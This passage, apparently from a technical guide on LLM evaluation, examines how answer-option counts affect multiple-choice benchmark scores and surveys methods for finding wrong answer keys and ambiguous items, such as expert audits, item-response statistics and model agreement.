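Reducing the number of options doesn't necessarily remove shortcuts either. Models could get many questions right on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by picking the odd one out among four options. Its creators released a version with one correct and one incorrect option, but the options-only model that Chandak and colleagues trained still scored 83% on it, where chance is 50%.

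### Four options against five on the same exam

MedQA's US medical questions come in a standard five-option version and a simplified four-option version. Nori and colleagues tested three models on both. The table shows their results when the prompt contained no worked examples. The last column is the gain that the know-or-guess formula predicts from having four options instead of five, (1 − c) × (1/4 − 1/5), with c calculated from the five-option score.

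| Model | Five options | Four options | Gain | Gain predicted from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-base | 81.38% | 84.45% | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |
| GPT-4 | 74.71% | 78.87% | 4.2 points | 1.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.62% | 50.82% | 6.2 points | 3.5 points |

All three models gained more than the formula predicts. They also did so when the prompts included five worked examples, gaining 2.8 to 6.5 points against predictions of 1.1 to 3.3. The excess for any one model could be partly noise, and the six comparisons aren't independent because they share the same questions. But the gain exceeded the prediction in all six, which partial knowledge would explain. If GPT-4 had narrowed every question it didn't know to two options, deleting a random distractor would have raised its score by 6.3 points. Its actual gain was between that figure and the prediction for blind guessing.

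Adjusting for guessing doesn't make the four-option and five-option versions of MedQA equivalent. GPT-4's adjusted score is 68.4% with five options and 71.8% with four. Even adjusted scores from the two versions shouldn't share a leaderboard column. The models tested date from 2023, and a model that knows nearly all the answers would show a smaller difference because it has fewer points to gain.

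The number of options may matter less when a model can calculate the answer and then look for it in the list. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...* (2025) compares 5-option and 11-option versions of 300 arithmetic word problems. The difference was not statistically significant for GPT-4o, although some other models did better with five options. But a sample of 300 could easily miss a real effect, since the formula predicts a drop of only half a point for a model that knows 95% of the answers.

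Training can also affect how well a model handles a particular option count. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) made versions of the same questions with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 options by randomly sampling distractors, then trained models on each version using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Models did best when the test questions had as many options as their training questions, and did worse as the difference grew. Keeping only four-option items may therefore favour models trained on four-option questions.

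### Why advice for human tests may not apply

Research on human tests favours even fewer options. In his 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of research, *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items*, Michael Rodriguez recommended three options because test-takers can answer more three-option questions in the same time. A test can then cover more of the subject without its scores becoming less reliable.

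That advantage depends on adding questions. A benchmark builder who only deletes distractors keeps the same number of questions but makes each one easier to guess correctly. Under the know-or-guess assumption, if a model knows 60% of the answers, a three-option test needs about 18% more questions than a four-option test to measure that share with the same precision. Reading time also limits models much less than it limits students taking an exam.

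The fourth option may be more useful for models as well. Fei and colleagues call a distractor informative if it is the most likely answer at some level of ability. They found that many recent benchmarks average more than one informative distractor per item. Three-option questions could still work with an average between one and two, because they have room for two distractors. But the builder would have to keep the most informative ones, and random deletion will often remove an informative one. A direct test would be to run many models on three-, four- and five-option versions of the same questions and compare how well each version separates strong models from weak ones.

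### Keeping every item

A builder can avoid both kinds of deletion by keeping every item and adjusting the scoring. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer on a question with k options loses 1/(k − 1) points, which is half a point with three options and a quarter of a point with five. Random guessing then averages zero on every question. If all questions have the same number of options, the average score equals guess-adjusted accuracy.

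Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend considering penalties for wrong answers while letting models skip questions. The penalty can discourage guessing only if the model can skip questions and knows the scoring rule. If it must answer every question, the penalty only changes the scale of the scores. They also suggest asking models to give a probability for each option, or to eliminate options until they are unsure. Both methods give credit for partial knowledge, which the know-or-guess formula ignores.

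When a test mixes questions with different numbers of options, the adjustment can reverse a close ranking. Suppose half the questions have three options and half have five. Model A scores 80% on the three-option questions and 60% on the five-option questions, while Model B scores 70% and 71%. B leads on plain accuracy, 70.5% to 70.0%, but A leads on adjusted accuracy, 60.0% to 59.4%. A's lead depends on an assumption that the evidence from wrong answers contradicts, so the adjusted scores shouldn't decide the ranking when the models are this close.

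Reporting accuracy separately for each option count lets readers compare models on questions with the same chance level. For a benchmark built from existing exams, this is usually better than deleting questions or distractors. Dropping the questions with a different number of options is reasonable when they make up only a percent or two of the test and are spread evenly across subjects.

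## Adding answer options to existing items

Benchmark builders can also make a test harder by adding options. Extra distractors lower the chance level and give a model more wrong answers to choose from when it doesn't know the right one. However, an added option may also be correct, which would leave the item with more than one right answer.

The best-known example is *MMLU Pro*, created in 2024 because leading models' scores on MMLU had bunched together, with several at 86% or 87%. Its developers suspected that three distractors per question made it too easy for models to use shortcuts.

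### From four options to ten

MMLU-Pro dropped the MMLU questions that most small models could answer, which left 8,051, and added science and mathematics problems from three other sources. GPT-4-Turbo then wrote distractors until every question had ten options.

Experts checked the answer keys and discarded questions that were incomplete or didn't suit the format. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rechecked all the options and flagged any distractor that might be correct, and the experts decided which of these to delete. They recorded 1,953 such cases in the MMLU part and 313 in the rest. The finished test has 12,032 questions with an average of 9.47 options each, and 83% of the questions still have ten.

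Each of the 1,953 cases is probably a question, not a single option. About 2,050 questions in the finished test have fewer than ten options, and together they lack about 6,400. That is far more than the 2,266 cases recorded, so one case could cover several deleted options. If each case is a question, nearly a quarter of the MMLU questions had at least one distractor that was also correct. The experts reviewed only the options that Gemini flagged, so they could have missed others.

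Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. GPT-4o fell from 88.7% to 72.6%. MMLU-Pro also removed easy questions and added hard ones, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the extra options alone.

### The same questions with two to ten options

*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* provides a closer measurement. It takes 9,417 ten-option questions from *MMLU Pro*, 8,004 for training and 1,413 for testing, and creates versions with 2 to 10 options. The next table gives the accuracy of two small models trained and tested on the same number of options. The guess-adjusted figures are calculated from the published accuracy.

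| Options | Llama 3.1 8B | Guess-adjusted | Qwen2 7B | Guess-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 60.5% | 77.6% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 59.9% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 56.9% | 57.5% | 49.0% |
| 8 | 60.9% | 55.3% | 52.1% | 45.3% |
| 10 | 58.6% | 54.0% | 50.1% | 44.5% |

When the number of options rose from four to ten, Llama's accuracy fell 11.4 points and Qwen2's fell 15.1. Random guessing on every question the models couldn't answer would have produced drops of 6.0 and 7.0 points, respectively. Fewer lucky guesses therefore explain about half of each drop. The other half suggests that the added distractors drew wrong answers from models that could have eliminated the original ones, as expert-checked distractors are meant to do.

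Llama did best on all five versions of the test when its training items had the same number of options as the test items. Qwen2 did best with matching counts on three versions, and on the other two it did best after training on the next higher or lower count.

Extending a test from four options to ten creates a mismatch for models trained on four-option questions, but the drop in accuracy in this experiment was small. On the ten-option test, Llama scored 2.4 points lower when trained on four options than when trained on ten, and Qwen2 scored 1.5 points lower. The test had 1,413 questions, too few to reliably distinguish differences this small from chance.

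### Borrowed options in a Turkish test

Expert review is expensive. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) examined the cheaper method of copying options from other questions. It extended 12,000 Turkish questions in 58 subject sections from five options to ten. For each question, a program searched the same section for related questions and collected up to 100 of their options. A language model, Gemma 4 26B, then chose five to add.

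Gemma was instructed to avoid options that were also correct, but it had to choose five even when every candidate was poor. Bayram's program could trace all 60,000 added options to the questions they came from. This confirmed that the text was copied accurately, but it did not show that the options were wrong answers to the new questions.

Of the 12,000 questions, 981 also appear in TR-MMLU, an older test with five answer options per question. Bayram used this overlap to make a paired comparison, running GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at low reasoning effort.

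| Questions | Number | Five options | Ten options | Change | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shared questions | 981 | 93.7% | 83.1% | −10.6 points | 115 | 11 |
| Negatively worded stems | 250 | 88.4% | 64.0% | −24.4 points | 66 | 5 |
| Other stems | 731 | 95.5% | 89.6% | −5.9 points | 49 | 6 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall fall runs from 8.5 to 12.7 points. The lower chance of guessing correctly explains almost none of this fall. The know-or-guess formula predicts a fall of only 0.8 points in plain accuracy, because a model that can answer most items rarely has to guess. Guess-adjusted accuracy fell from 92.1% to 81.2%.

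Of the 115 lost answers, GPT-6 Astra chose a borrowed option in 102, chose an original distractor in 11, and gave no valid answer in two. The high share of borrowed options is expected, since the model had already rejected the original distractors on these questions. Bayram also shuffled the options, which could have changed some answers by itself. But the 11 answers lost to original distractors match the 11 gained, so shuffling probably had little effect on the total, except through any effect on the choice of borrowed options.

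### When an added option is also correct

Negatively worded questions account for much of the fall in accuracy, because most terms taken from elsewhere in a subject are correct answers to a question that asks for an exception. Suppose a question asks which animal is not a mammal, and the options are whale, bat, otter, dolphin and trout. If the program adds "frog" from another zoology question, the item has two right answers, but only "trout" is marked correct in the key.

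Bayram found the negative stems by searching for Turkish words and endings that mean "not", "except" or "wrong". On the 250 shared questions with such stems, 64 of the 66 lost answers went to borrowed options. If these questions had lost only 5.9 points like the others, the overall fall would have been the same 5.9 points instead of 10.6, so the excess on negative stems accounts for about 44% of the fall.

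Negative wording alone is a weaker explanation. GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.2 points lower on negative stems than on other stems across all 6,200 TR-MMLU questions, but 25.3 points lower across the 12,000 ten-option questions. Four smaller models also scored 21 to 32 points lower on negative stems in the ten-option test.

Bayram had two reviewers check a sample of 200 ten-option questions for second correct answers. One found more than one defensible answer in 47 questions, while the other found this in 31 and left 25 unresolved. The first accepted both the official answer and a borrowed option in 43 questions, and the second did so in 15. Weighted to represent the whole test, those counts correspond to 15.6% and 6.3% of questions. The second figure could be as high as 14.3%, depending on the unresolved cases.

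If a model picked at random between two right answers, it would be marked wrong on half the affected questions on average. If 6.3% to 15.6% of questions were affected, its score would fall by about 3 to 8 percentage points. That range includes the 4.7 points from the excess on negative stems, so second correct answers could plausibly explain that part of the fall.

The audit is too weak to support a precise rate. Both reviewers were native Turkish speakers with university degrees, but neither was an expert in every subject. Bayram could not establish whether they had used AI, and a script had produced some of the second reviewer's records. The corrections to those records also drew on the first reviewer's answers, so the two reviews are not independent. Bayram therefore presents the test as a way to study the problem and doesn't recommend using it to rank models.

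Distractors written by a model can have the same defect. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, a model rewrote distractors for 5,000 medical questions over seven rounds. An automated check for equivalent meanings caught 222 questions (4.4%) in which at least one candidate meant the same as the correct answer. One example was thiamine, another name for vitamin B1. Such a check would still pass "frog" in the mammal question, because "frog" and "trout" don't mean the same thing.

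### Irrelevant options

Extra options can lower scores even when they are plainly wrong. In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) added city names as answer options to WMDP-bio, a four-option test of hazardous biological knowledge. A question about which body cavity contains the pituitary gland might then have Kyoto, Minsk and Lagos as options alongside the cranial cavity. These options wouldn't confuse a person who knew some biology.

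The models lost 9% to 13% of their original scores with ten options and 11% to 17% with 26. A model that started at 85% would lose about 8 to 11 points with ten options. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by a similar amount on the Turkish questions, even though none of the cities could have been a second correct answer. A score can therefore drop by ten points even when the questions require no more knowledge than before.

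Ivanov and Volkov shuffled the options and averaged three runs, but they didn't test reasoning models, which they expected to be less affected. Their result can't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's drop in accuracy came from having to read a longer list of options.

They also made a harder version of a small MMLU sample by asking two questions at once and increasing the options to ten. Larger models scored within about five points, on average, of their results on *MMLU Pro*, even though *MMLU Pro* had new, harder problems and expert review, while the modified sample mainly had a more awkward format.

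Option order is another possible cause of a lower score, especially for weak models. On the full ten-option Turkish test, the accuracy of Qwen3.5 4B ranged from 17.4% to 56.1% depending on the position of the correct answer. For GPT-6 Astra, the range was 79.4% to 85.1%. Each position had a different set of questions, so these ranges don't isolate the effect of moving an answer.

Bayram has designed an experiment to separate these effects but has not yet run it. One version keeps only the original five options, and another adds the borrowed ones after them as F to J. Comparing the two would measure the effect of the additions without any reordering. Two more versions mix the borrowed options in with the originals, one keeping the originals in the same relative order and the other shuffling everything.

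### When the model can work out the answer

Even when a model can work out the answer, extra options can make it choose the wrong one. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* shows this by scoring the model's reasoning separately from the option it chose. Its problems had 5 or 11 options, the last of which was always "Something else". For arithmetic problems, the wrong options included values 5% and 20% away from the correct answer.

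Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, often worked out the correct answer but chose the wrong option. When the correct number was always on the list, its choices were 21.7 points less accurate with 11 options than with five, while its reasoning was only 5.0 points less accurate. When "Something else" was sometimes the correct option, its choices became 12.0 points less accurate, while its reasoning became 4.8 points more accurate.

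On 300 logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose the correct option 3.0 to 7.7 points less often with 11 options, depending on the arrangement. The change in its reasoning accuracy ranged from −1.8 to +4.3 points. The extra options therefore mainly affected how well it selected an answer, which the builder may not want to measure.

### One hundred options

The most extreme version uses a task in which adding options is unlikely to create a second correct answer. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among correctly written ones. Three spell checkers had to agree on each sentence, and Lee and Son excluded forms that Korean usage allows to vary. These rules removed 252 of 1,002 candidates.

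They tested 30 sentences with errors, each with 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 options. For every sentence and option count, they ran 1,000 trials, drawing new distractors and shuffling the options each time. The distractors came from two pools, one with only simpler distractors and one covering the full range of difficulty. The table gives accuracy adjusted for guessing.

| Model | Simple pool, 4 options | Simple pool, 100 options | Full pool, 4 options | Full pool, 100 options |
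|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 71.4% |
| A.X-4.0 | 96.9% | 95.1% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 98.5% | 79.8% | 90.1% | 20.4% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 99.8% | 71.2% | 74.9% | 13.1% |

A second table in the paper gives Gemini 3 Pro 82.5% instead of 85.6%, which doesn't change the pattern.

Lee and Son conclude that scores with few options can overstate a model's competence. But accuracy would fall even if a model judged every sentence equally well at both lengths, because a longer list gives it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each distractor has a small, independent chance q of looking more wrong than the real error. With N options:

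accuracy = (1 − q)^(N − 1)

On the full pool, Gemini 3 Pro had a plain accuracy of 98.8% with four options, which gives a q of about 0.4%. The formula predicts 67% accuracy with 100 options, well below the 86% the model achieved. The other four models also beat their predictions on this pool, probably because their mistakes were concentrated on a few hard sentences. The drops in accuracy therefore don't prove that the four-option scores were inflated. Adjusting for guessing removes the effect of lucky answers but doesn't correct for the extra chances to make a mistake.

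The longer list did make small differences between models easier to see. On the full pool, the two Gemini models were 2 points apart with four options and 14 points apart with 100. The longer list also reversed the ranking of HyperCLOVAX-Think and A.X-4.0. HyperCLOVAX-Think led by about 5 points with four options but trailed by 36 with 100.

That reversal reflects both how the models handle lists and how well they know Korean spelling. With 100 options from the full pool, HyperCLOVAX-Think chose about 71% of its answers from the first 20 positions, although the errors were spread randomly through the list. A.X-4.0 chose less than 10% of its answers from those positions. A builder who used these items to compare spelling knowledge alone would therefore exaggerate the gap between the two models.

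Prompt length is a less convincing explanation for most of the models. A.X-4.0 scored 95.1% on prompts with 100 simple sentences, which averaged 2,390 tokens, but 56.2% with the full pool, where prompts averaged 3,084 tokens. Lee and Son also added irrelevant text before or after the question. With 100 options from the full pool, this lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points for either Gemini model and 4.7 points for A.X-4.0. HyperCLOVAX-Think was an exception, losing 48 points on the simple pool when English text was added in the less favourable position.

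The experiment covers one task and 30 errors. A.X-4.0's score of 56.2% has an interval of 53.5% to 58.8% if the 1,000 trials are treated as the sample, but 38.5% to 73.8% if the errors are. More trials make the estimate for these 30 sentences more precise but provide little information about other spelling errors.

### What good distractors add

When distractors are well chosen, the wrong option a model picks can provide information about its ability that accuracy alone does not. Fei and colleagues measured this with Fisher information, which describes how precisely an answer indicates ability. Knowing which wrong option a model chose added 101% to the information from knowing only whether it was right. This is roughly equivalent to doubling the number of questions, and would reduce the standard error of an ability estimate by about 30%.

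Ordinary accuracy gives every wrong answer zero points, so it doesn't use the extra information in the choice of distractor. To benefit from that information, a benchmark builder has to score which distractor was chosen, as Fei and colleagues do with their statistical model.

They also found that newer benchmarks tend to have more informative distractors per item. That is encouraging, but their definition depends only on which options models choose, so it can include unrecognised correct answers. If strong models prefer "frog" in the mammal question, it counts as an informative distractor. A builder should therefore check the distractors that the strongest models choose most often before treating them as a sign of quality.

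### Interpreting a lower score

Adding answer options reduces lucky guesses, but the benefit is modest. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random, a four-option test needs about 31% more questions to match the precision of a ten-option test. Distractors that attract models with partial knowledge can add more benefit, because they separate models that could otherwise reach the same answer by elimination. Neither benefit requires exactly ten options, and research on human tests supports using three.

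A lower score is good evidence of a better test only if the added options are wrong and the lost points reflect gaps in the knowledge or skill the test is meant to measure. There is some evidence that *MMLU Pro* is a better test than MMLU. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by 8.9 points on MMLU Pro, compared with 2.2 on MMLU. Changing the wording of the prompt typically moved scores by about 2 points, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU. MMLU Pro's harder questions may have caused part of both improvements, so neither result proves that ten options are better than four.

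Benchmark builders can separate the causes of a drop in accuracy by making two versions of the test, one with irrelevant options added and one with real distractors added in the same positions. The drop from the original test to the version with irrelevant options measures the effect of presentation, and any further drop comes from the content of the distractors. Subject experts can then read the questions on which strong models switched to an added option, which would have been 102 questions in the Turkish comparison.

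If an added option turns out to be correct, the builder should delete it even if the question then has fewer options than the others. The reviewers of *MMLU Pro* did this. Bayram recommends that any revision of the Turkish test allow fewer added options, or reject a question when nobody can find five options that are definitely wrong.

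## Finding wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions

An item can pass every structural filter and still have the wrong answer key. One calculus problem asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path to the ground, and the textbook answer is 209.1 metres. The ten-option version in MMLU Pro includes 209.1 but lists 198.7 as the key. Land and Bikel found the same wrong key in JudgeBench, a later benchmark that had copied the item.

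Other items have no single right answer. In one math word problem, the first paid hour of a carriage ride costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". Three paid hours come to $75 if both later hours cost $30, or to $105 if the price doubles every hour. Both totals are among the options, and the answer key lists $75.

Both records have a complete stem, distinct options and a valid key, so finding the defect requires a content audit. Builders use four main methods.

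| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert re-annotation | Wrong keys, unclear wording, several right answers | Items outside the sample, and errors the experts don't recognise | Expert time |
| Response statistics | Items that strong models get wrong more often than weak ones | Items that all models answer alike | Answers from dozens of models |
| Agreement among models | Wrong keys on questions that strong models find easy | Ambiguous items, and wrong keys that even one model matches | Answers from several strong models |
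| Model judges with written rules | Poor wording and badly written options | Wrong keys in well-written items | Many model calls per item |

Two measures describe how well an audit works:

precision = bad items flagged ÷ all items flagged

recall = bad items flagged ÷ all bad items

If a detection method has low precision, reviewers waste time on sound items, and if it has low recall, bad items stay in the test. Recall is harder to measure, as it was for OpenTWBench's figure filter.

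### Expert re-annotation

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) presents MMLU-Redux, the best-known expert audit. Fourteen experts reviewed 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and gave each faulty one an error type.

| Type | Error | How it can arise |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Unclear question | The stem refers to "equation 16", which is missing |
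| 1b | Unclear options | A program splits one option into two |
| 2a | No correct answer | Someone cuts five options to four and drops the right one |
| 2b | Several correct answers | A distractor is a synonym of the correct answer |
| 2c | Wrong key | The source gives B, but the benchmark records C |

The experts first decided whether the question and options were clear. If so, they checked whether exactly one option was correct, then compared that option with the answer key. Where they could find the question's original source, they used it to confirm any errors.

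More than 9% of the 5,700 sampled questions had an error. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions, or about 900 of 14,042, have one. The sample's rate is higher because it includes 100 questions from every subject regardless of size, and some of the subjects with the highest error rates are small.

Virology had by far the highest error rate, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions analysed. About a third of the 100 had a wrong key, and about 15 were unclear. In one item, the answer marked correct for preventing Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa. Many of the wrong keys belong to simple questions, so the team suspects that a program misread the source, which in most cases was a virology textbook. With a sample of 100, the true error rate for virology could be up to ten percentage points higher or lower. This rate is a poor guide to other subjects.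 In econometrics, for example, most questions were correct.

Experts also disagree with each other about which items contain errors. Gema and colleagues measured agreement in five error-prone subjects with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for whether an item had any error was 1.0 in formal logic but 0.67 in virology. If two annotators each reject 57% of the items, a kappa of 0.67 means they disagree on about one item in six.

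Some questions have no answer that an expert could confirm. The law questions assume US law without mentioning it. Two reputable datasets give different answers to a Global Facts question about how corrupt people thought Ethiopia's political parties were in 2013. The annotators had to consult outside sources for almost every question in that subject.

After 14 experts had reviewed part of MMLU, 8,342 questions were still unchecked, so the other methods mostly help choose which questions an expert should read.

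### Items that strong models get wrong

If an item is sound, models that do well on the rest of the test should do better on it than models that do badly. A wrong key can reverse this pattern, because strong models more often choose the correct answer, which the key marks as wrong.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, turn this idea into a ranking of suspicious items. The simplest of their statistics is the item-total correlation:

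r_j = Cov(X_j, S) ÷ (σ_Xj × σ_S)

Here X_j records whether each model got item j right (1) or wrong (0), S is each model's total score, Cov is covariance and σ is standard deviation. Suppose five models have total scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. If only the top three get an item right, the item's correlation with total score is +0.87. If only the bottom two get it right, the correlation is −0.87, and a reviewer should check the key.

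The method assumes, as most leaderboards do, that one total score captures everything the test measures about a model. If that holds, the chance of a right answer rises with the same ability on every item. Two quantities that both rise with ability can't be negatively correlated, so a clearly negative correlation means that something is wrong with the item or the assumption. The assumption can fail when a test mixes unrelated skills. For example, a sound question about Thai manners could correlate negatively with a total score based mostly on algebra.

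In their main experiment, Truong and colleagues ranked the items of nine benchmarks by a related statistic, each item's average correlation with all the other items. They calculated it from the answers of 40 to 91 models, and reviewers then read the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 had real flaws, a precision of 84%.

One of the flawed items asks for a story about a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur" and tests whether models refuse to write a demeaning stereotype. Models that didn't recognize "bird" as slang for a woman scored better, because they wrote harmless stories about birds.

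Besides wrong keys and ambiguous questions, the 84% includes grading faults, such as a program that accepts "$7" but rejects "$7.00". In the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the team found about 30 invalid ones, nearly all because of grading. Fifty questions picked at random from those 100 would have included about 15 invalid ones, so precision means little without the rate of invalid questions in the whole test.

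High precision at the top of a list also doesn't guarantee high recall. An earlier review had found 88 invalid questions among the 997 that Truong and colleagues used from GSM8K. A reviewer who stopped after 50 questions could find at most 57% of those, even if every flag were right. The true total was higher, because the team's expert found 16 more.

The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 items, but it needs answers from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Models that share training data and design make similar mistakes, so answers from 80 versions of one model would provide much less information.

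### Fitting a curve to each item

A very hard item can look suspicious too, because nearly every model misses it. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, helps to separate hard items from wrong ones. Land and Bikel use a version with four parameters per item:

P = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model with ability θ matches the key. The item's difficulty is b, and the parameter a determines how steeply P rises with θ. A very weak model matches the key with probability c and a very strong one with probability d. On a hard but sound item, P stays low for all but the best models, for which it rises towards 1. If the key is wrong, P falls as ability increases.

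Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flag the item if the d = 0 curve fits its answers better. To keep bad items from distorting the ability scale, they first estimate θ from 16,300 items on which better models clearly did better.

They applied this to 19,164 items from seven benchmarks and flagged 874. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no clearly better answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. The following estimates are calculated from those rounded percentages.

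| | Bad items | Sound items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 708 | 166 | 874 |
| Not flagged | 549 | 17,741 | 18,290 |

Precision is 708 ÷ 874, or 81%, and recall is 708 ÷ (708 + 549), or about 56%. Only 3% of the unflagged items are bad, but there are so many unflagged items that they contain about 44% of all the bad ones.

Checking only the most suspicious items gives better precision but worse recall. Among the top 200, excluding those without a clear best answer, 95% were mislabelled.

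GPT-5.4 judged the items behind these figures after reading arguments from models on both sides, so it may make the same mistakes as the models whose answers produced the flags. Land and Bikel read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes marked a key as correct when the choice was a matter of taste.

Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models answered differently from the key gave much of the benefit without fitting any curves, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. The curves also need a large panel of models. Their precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models and 97% with 57, but 71% with seven.

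The method's false alarms are typically questions with a tempting distractor. Weak models guess, while stronger ones, with partial knowledge, choose the same wrong option. A wrong key produces the same pattern. Land and Bikel flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written and checked by experts. They counted all six as false alarms without rechecking the keys, so one or two could be real errors. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three GPQA Diamond questions. It found independent support for the key being wrong in one, ambiguity in another, and a repeated distractor in the third.

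Correlations and curves don't work when every model gets the same result on an item, because the item doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. Land and Bikel had to set aside 1,685 items for this reason. Every model was right on nearly all of these, but on 27 every generative model disagreed with the key. They read those 27 by hand and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be matters of taste.

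### When all models reject the key

If every model chooses the same answer and it differs from the key, that therefore looks like strong evidence of an error in the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this idea on MMLU in a December 2026 preprint. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option, which differed from the key.

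The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts preferred a third answer on the other. Six cases were unresolved, so precision is between 91% and 100%.

In one question, an American buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer marked correct in the key is that US net exports and GDP both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which matches standard textbook accounting because the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports.

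Recall was much worse, at 40%. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and all 12 models agreed on an answer different from the original key for only 34 of them. Because the method requires unanimity, it misses a wrong key if even one model chooses the keyed answer or a different option from the others.

Yue and Vance also found 29 errors that MMLU-Redux had not covered. With these added to the original 85, unanimity flagged 63 of 114 known errors, or 55%. The 40% is the fairer estimate of recall because experts compiled the list of 85 independently of the method, whereas the method itself found all 29 additions.

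A looser rule finds more errors but raises more false alarms. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of medical questions, including 94 that all 12 tested models missed, with at least eight choosing the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and a second reviewer rejected the key in 59 of the 94 (63%), but the second reviewer's own answer matched the majority's answer in only 45 of the 94. If that reviewer was right, replacing the key with the majority's answer would have been a mistake in about half of the 94 cases.

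### Why agreement is weak proof

If models made mistakes independently, they would almost never all choose the same wrong answer. For example, if 12 models each got 10% of four-option questions wrong and picked distractors at random, the chance of all 12 choosing the same wrong option on a given question would be about one in 10¹⁷.

Real models often make the same mistakes. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, measured this on MMStar, a test of 1,500 questions about images. When two of their three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. Shuffling the answers between questions, which removes any shared reaction to a particular question, lowered the figure to 26–27%.

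Some of that overlap comes from wrong keys, because when a key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are scored as making the same mistake. But wrong keys are unlikely to explain all of it, since models train on much of the same text and can pick the same distractor as a result.

Every readable model answer disagreed with the answer key on 134 MMStar questions (8.9%). For 17 of these, only two of the three models gave a readable answer. Degtiarev and colleagues call all 134 questions candidates for review and don't claim that the keys are wrong. Another team found a similar error rate using new human labels, but the two lists may not contain the same questions. The candidates are also most common among perception questions, where three fairly small models could easily misread an image in the same way.

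The value of unanimity depends on how often models share a mistake on sound items. For example, a test might have 1,000 items, 30 of them with wrong keys, and unanimity might flag 12 of the 30. If the models also agree on a wrong answer to one sound item in a thousand, there is about one false alarm, and precision is 92%. If they do so on 3% of sound items, there are 29 false alarms, and precision falls to 29%. A low rate of shared mistakes probably explains much of why unanimity worked so well for Yue and Vance, because MMLU is easy for leading models and they had few chances to make the same mistake.

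Getting the same answer from one model repeatedly is even weaker evidence that the answer key is wrong. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), JEV answered 1,700 questions eight times each, with the options in different orders. It was wrong on more than a third of the questions where it gave the same answer all eight times. Reordering the options can expose a model's preference for a position, but a model that has learned something false will still choose the same wrong answer.

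Agreement among models is also easy to miscount. Degtiarev and colleagues found that an early version of their program had replaced some model answers with the answer from the key. After they fixed the bug, they counted eleven times as many questions where all the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key.

### Model judges and written rules

A model can also read an item and judge its quality. *BenchMarker*, the toolkit by Balepur and colleagues, checks items for shortcuts, copies online and writing errors. To find writing errors, it uses 19 rules that educators developed for student exams, such as having a single best answer, plausible distractors and no "all of the above". A model judges each item against one rule at a time, with a definition and six examples in the prompt.

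Two researchers labelled thousands of items by hand to validate the judges, and the team also used an existing set of labelled student exams. The table shows how often a judge matched the human labels, and how often a program that marked every item as sound would have matched them.

| Flaw | Judge | Agreement with people | Calling every item sound | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy online | GPT-5 with Google search | 71% | 46% | 0.44 |
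| Shortcut | GPT-5 | 82% | 64% | 0.61 |
| Writing error, AI benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 74% | 0.53 |
| Writing error, student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 93% | 0.33 |

The last row has the highest agreement but the lowest kappa. Writing errors are rare in student exams, so a program that never flags anything would agree with people 93% of the time, with a recall of zero. Simple agreement is therefore a poor way to judge an audit tool when most items are sound.

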